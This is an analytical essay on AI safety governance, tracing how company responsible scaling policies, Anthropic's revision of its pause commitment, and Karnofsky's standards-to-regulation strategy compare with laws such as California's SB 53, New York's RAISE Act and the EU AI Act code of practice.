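Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He said he had always expected these policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and had generally mentioned escape clauses when writing about them. Anthropic had also always kept the right to revise its policy. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had recommended releasing such policies early and improving them later, as companies do with products. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression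 of a binding promise, but was surprised that critics gave so few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

This is a fair defence of Karnofsky, and Habryka agreed that Karnofsky's comments had been clear and consistent, but it is a much weaker defence of Anthropic. According to GovAI, the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this escape clause to any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. So for the first year, anyone who read the policy as a promise to pause was more or less right. Anthropic's right to revise the policy doesn't help its defence much either, because a promise means little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

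Anthropic lost some trust by rewriting its policy. GovAI's researchers largely agree with its reasons for the change, but they understand why people might now doubt its new promises. They think regaining that trust depends on whether Anthropic follows through on the new policy.

### What other companies did

The policies spread, as Karnofsky had hoped, and GovAI counted 11 other companies that had adopted something similar by early 2026. Escape clauses also spread. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. GovAI's researchers worried that Anthropic's rewrite would give other companies an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing anything like a Risk Report. Karnofsky would like other companies to copy the new version, and expects good reports from one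 company to put pressure on the rest.

Companies that have safety policies can still be poorly prepared. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assessed seven companies and gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. None got better than a D for its planning against existential risks. These grades cover safety practices in general, so they don't measure how well companies keep their own promises.

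In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would delay its next frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company would hold the model back for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and for longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Karnofsky's prediction still holds, because six weeks is not long and the pause applies to general release, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

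The delay is evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The shares might have risen for other reasons, and investors may react differently to a delay long enough for competitors to overtake the company.

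## From company practice to law

Karnofsky thought companies' voluntary promises would lay the groundwork for laws. He did not expect companies to keep those promises when breaking them would be very profitable. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* describes a scenario in which a few companies start following a standard, which creates work for people who write standards, design tests and audit the results. When a government decides to regulate AI, it hires those people and copies their rules. Karnofsky offers this as his impression of how governments generally behave.

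Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper of September 2024 gives a rough timetable. Companies would try out if-then commitments for a year or two, after which formal industry standards and outside audits would start to matter. Regulation could follow as soon as the practices were mature enough, perhaps in about two years. That December, he suggested lighter laws that governments could pass sooner. One would make companies publish their risk management practices and perhaps have them audited, but let the companies decide the details. Another would set up an agency that could hire good people but had little power until it had earned credibility. He wanted early laws to be loose because every change to a law means a new political battle.

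Governments hired people from this small field. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had founded the organisation whose testing team became METR.

### Precedents in other industries

In 2023 Karnofsky offered at least $75 an hour for studies of how standards had worked elsewhere. In his call for proposals, *Seeking paid case studies on standards*, he asked whether there was much precedent for voluntary standards shaping later regulation. He received several dozen studies. In *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, Karnofsky (2024) released a list of those he could share, but he had not found time to write up his own conclusions.

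One of the best-known cases counts against Karnofsky's view. In 1974 biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and scientists abroad did the same. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that were binding for the researchers it funded and voluntary for companies. Hadshar (2023), in *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, concludes with 70 percent confidence that voluntary standards prevented regulation in at least this case, which is what the scientists who organised the pause had wanted.

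Binding American rules on dangerous pathogens came about differently. In 1995 a white supremacist ordered plague bacteria by mail, and Congress passed the first controls the following year. It tightened them after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. According to Hadshar, a rich American could still legally build a dangerous flu virus in the basement, as long as the purpose was peaceful.

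Canada has a much stricter law, passed in 2009 and fully in force since 2015. Laboratories need a licence to work with listed pathogens. In an emergency the health minister can suspend a licence orally, and the laboratory then has five days to get rid of its samples. Hadshar (2023), in *A case study of regulation done well?*, knew of no influence on the law from earlier voluntary standards. This may be slightly too strong, because an outline of the rules from the Public Health Agency of Canada required laboratories to follow the agency's existing biosafety guidelines. But the agency had written those guidelines itself, so the government was making its own advice compulsory rather than copying company practice.

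Banking is a better precedent for Karnofsky. The Basel Accords are international standards that mainly govern how much capital banks must hold against losses. They aren't legally binding, but more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted them to some degree, usually by writing them into national law. *Scaling and sustaining standards*, the study of this case, traces the committee behind them to the collapse of a German bank in 1974. The committee published its first capital standard 14 years later, after pressure from the United States, which feared that Japanese banks were profiting from laxer rules. The study recommends starting voluntary AI standards right away, mostly to put in place the people and infrastructure for later ones, but warns against relying on standards to delay AI, because consensus takes so long. Here too, the people who wrote the standards already had power over the banks,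 as central bankers and supervisors.

The American Chemistry Council, a chemical industry trade body, introduced its *Responsible Care Security Code* in 2002. The council reports that local, state and federal governments recognise the code as a model, but this recognition does not require companies to follow it. Federal security rules for chemical plants followed in 2007, and Congress let them lapse in July 2023.

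Voluntary standards do sometimes become law, but in these cases it helped a lot if officials had written the standard or something had already gone badly wrong. Karnofsky, by contrast, wanted companies to write the first AI standards and governments to act before a catastrophe. Mueller and Yoo (2026) don't think standards need to become law. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, they defend voluntary standards, written by consensus in an open process, as the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, since ideal governance is out of reach.

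### What California, New York and Europe copied

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, closely resembles the first of the light laws Karnofsky had suggested nine months earlier. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic capabilities, its thresholds and precautions, and how it protects unreleased model weights. These frameworks contain much the same material as the policies companies had been publishing since 2023, and Anthropic supported the bill partly on the grounds that leading developers already did most of what it required.

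SB 53 also creates legal obligations that a voluntary policy can't. A company must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and it may not punish employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the state can't order a company to withhold a model, and a company can loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause.

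The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the rest close to California's law. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in its financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect in January 2027.

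California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both states ended up requiring the tests and paperwork in company policies, but not the part that could stop a model. Karnofsky's explanation, from February 2026, is that the policymakers he has dealt with care enormously about whether a precaution would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require things companies already do. No company had ever stopped for long because of its own policy, so lawmakers had no such practice to copy.

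The European Union went further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must still comply with the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

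That chapter looks a lot like a responsible scaling policy. A company defines levels of risk, mostly by what its models can do, and decides in advance which levels are acceptable. It must leave a margin for error, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and plan security against insiders as well as outside thieves. Measure 4.2 commits the company to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

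In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that no regulation had come close to requiring specific ambitious precautions or a pause under certain circumstances. One critic replied that Measure 4.2 of the code does require that. Read literally, it does, since a company that finds a risk unacceptable must stop until it has dealt with the risk. But the company also decides what counts as acceptable and whether its model qualifies, so one that doesn't want to stop can usually find a reason to continue. Karnofsky is right that the code doesn't set a danger level at which every company must stop.

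Much therefore depends on whether the European Commission will overrule a company's own assessment. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the three regimes, only the European one can take a model off the market. Even so, a developer could withdraw its model from Europe and keep training and selling it elsewhere.

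A member of the committee writing technical standards for the AI Act made a related point in a reply to Karnofsky's call for case studies. If a committee's experts can't agree on any way to verify that a system is safe enough, their standard offers no route to compliance. This wouldn't amount to a ban, because the Act gives developers other ways to show that a system is legal, but the burden of showing it would fall on them. That matters a great deal when nobody can prove much either way about a system's safety.

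### The federal picture

Congress has passed nothing comparable, so the most important American rules are state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

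This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which recommends that developers of very powerful AI should have to make the case that it is safe. The leaked bill instead puts the burden of proof on the government, which would have little chance of proving imminent catastrophe in time in the grey zone. Anthropic may have judged that a weak law was the best it could get. Even so, it was proposing a federal law that left out the central idea of the voluntary commitments it had done the most to develop.

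Others in Congress want much more. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and pause advanced AI development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

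Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Karnofsky's timetable was roughly right for the states, which passed laws within about a year of his paper, though they acted before there were mature standards or an established auditing profession. Congress still has to choose between writing something like company practice into law and limiting development directly.

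### A compromise or a distraction

Karnofsky would have preferred direct limits. In *We're Not Ready*, from October 2023, he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause general improvements to AI, production of the chips most useful for training large models, and advances in algorithms. The pause might last for decades, interrupted by brief periods of cautious progress. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at between 10 and 90 percent if powerful AI arrived soon on roughly the current path.

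Karnofsky was much less sure about the partial pauses that campaigners might get. A ban only on large training runs would let chips and algorithms keep improving, and if the ban ended, progress could be faster than if nobody had paused. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought one that depended on executive orders would probably be bad, since the next president might cancel it.

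Karnofsky therefore backed responsible scaling policies as a compromise. Once people had agreed that some discoveries would justify stopping, they could argue about which ones. He stated that the policies were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies impose on themselves. If political support for regulation was strong, he expected governments to treat company policies as a minimum.

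Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe accuse people who take this approach of lying. They had met many people who privately thought AI progress should stop but publicly promoted scaling policies, which made anyone who called for a stop look like an extremist. They complain that Anthropic's chief executive had used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. One reader answered that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. I think this answers the charge of lying, especially for Karnofsky, who had published his preference for a pause. But an honest compromise can still make the more ambitious policy look unreasonable.

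Oliver Habryka argues more broadly that the strategy was a mistake. He says that in 2023, people worried about AI could have told policymakers that progress was already too fast and pressed for limits on the computing power companies may use. He guesses that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went instead into tests and the commitments based on them. Others in the field dispute that share, pointing to continued work on understanding and reducing misalignment. Habryka also thinks direct regulation has turned out to have more support than conditional regulation.

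Karnofsky disagrees, though he concedes that there has been far less political will to slow AI down than he hoped, and that some of the original hopes for scaling policies now look untenable. He considers this even worse news for the campaign for an immediate pause. When he replied to Habryka, he had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, and more interest in rules based on managing risk.

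The laws passed so far support Karnofsky's position, since all of them resemble company policies and none caps computing power. But they don't show what would have happened if the same people had spent three years arguing for a cap. The Sanders and Casar bill is evidence that direct limits now have at least some support in Congress, though two sponsors are far from a majority. One reader of *We're Not Ready* pointed out that surveys suggest the public would support a pause, but another doubted that this support would survive a ban on better chips, which would eliminate many jobs and lower stock prices. Habryka's side has the stronger argument about who sets the terms, because lawmakers copied frameworks that companies designed and can still rewrite.

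### Enforcement abroad

A law in one country does little about a dangerous system built in another. Karnofsky thinks people give up on international standards too easily because they assume everyone would have to sign a treaty. In the playbook post, he points out that the United States has used soft power, threats and cyberattacks to impose its wishes on other countries without treaties or permission, and could do a lot of this if the stakes were high enough.

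Coercion has precedents. American pressure helped bring about the first Basel standard, and the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and China is far better able to retaliate than Iran was. Coercion would also look hypocritical from a government that had not restrained its own companies. Two experts in biological risk told Hadshar that some countries will never adopt American standards on principle, which is a good reason to have international ones as well. The Carnegie Endowment paper is more cautious than the playbook, and says that if-then commitments will probably need international coordination in the long run.

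Carl Shulman's caution applies even if enforcement mostly works. At the fourfold annual growth he estimates, a developer who ignores the rules and has one sixteenth of the leader's resources is only log 16 / log 4 = 2 years behind. Each further halving of that developer's resources adds only log 2 / log 4, or half a year, and is likely to be harder to achieve than the last. To hold the developer back for ten years, enforcers would have to keep its resources to about a millionth of the leader's.

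This calculation assumes that the outlaw's computing power keeps growing at the same rate. If enforcement also slowed growth to twofold a year, closing the same sixteenfold gap would take four years, and each halving would add a full year. Slowing growth would mean restricting chip production and the spread of better algorithms. Karnofsky included both restrictions in his ideal pause, but the congressional moratorium he thought would probably be good included neither.
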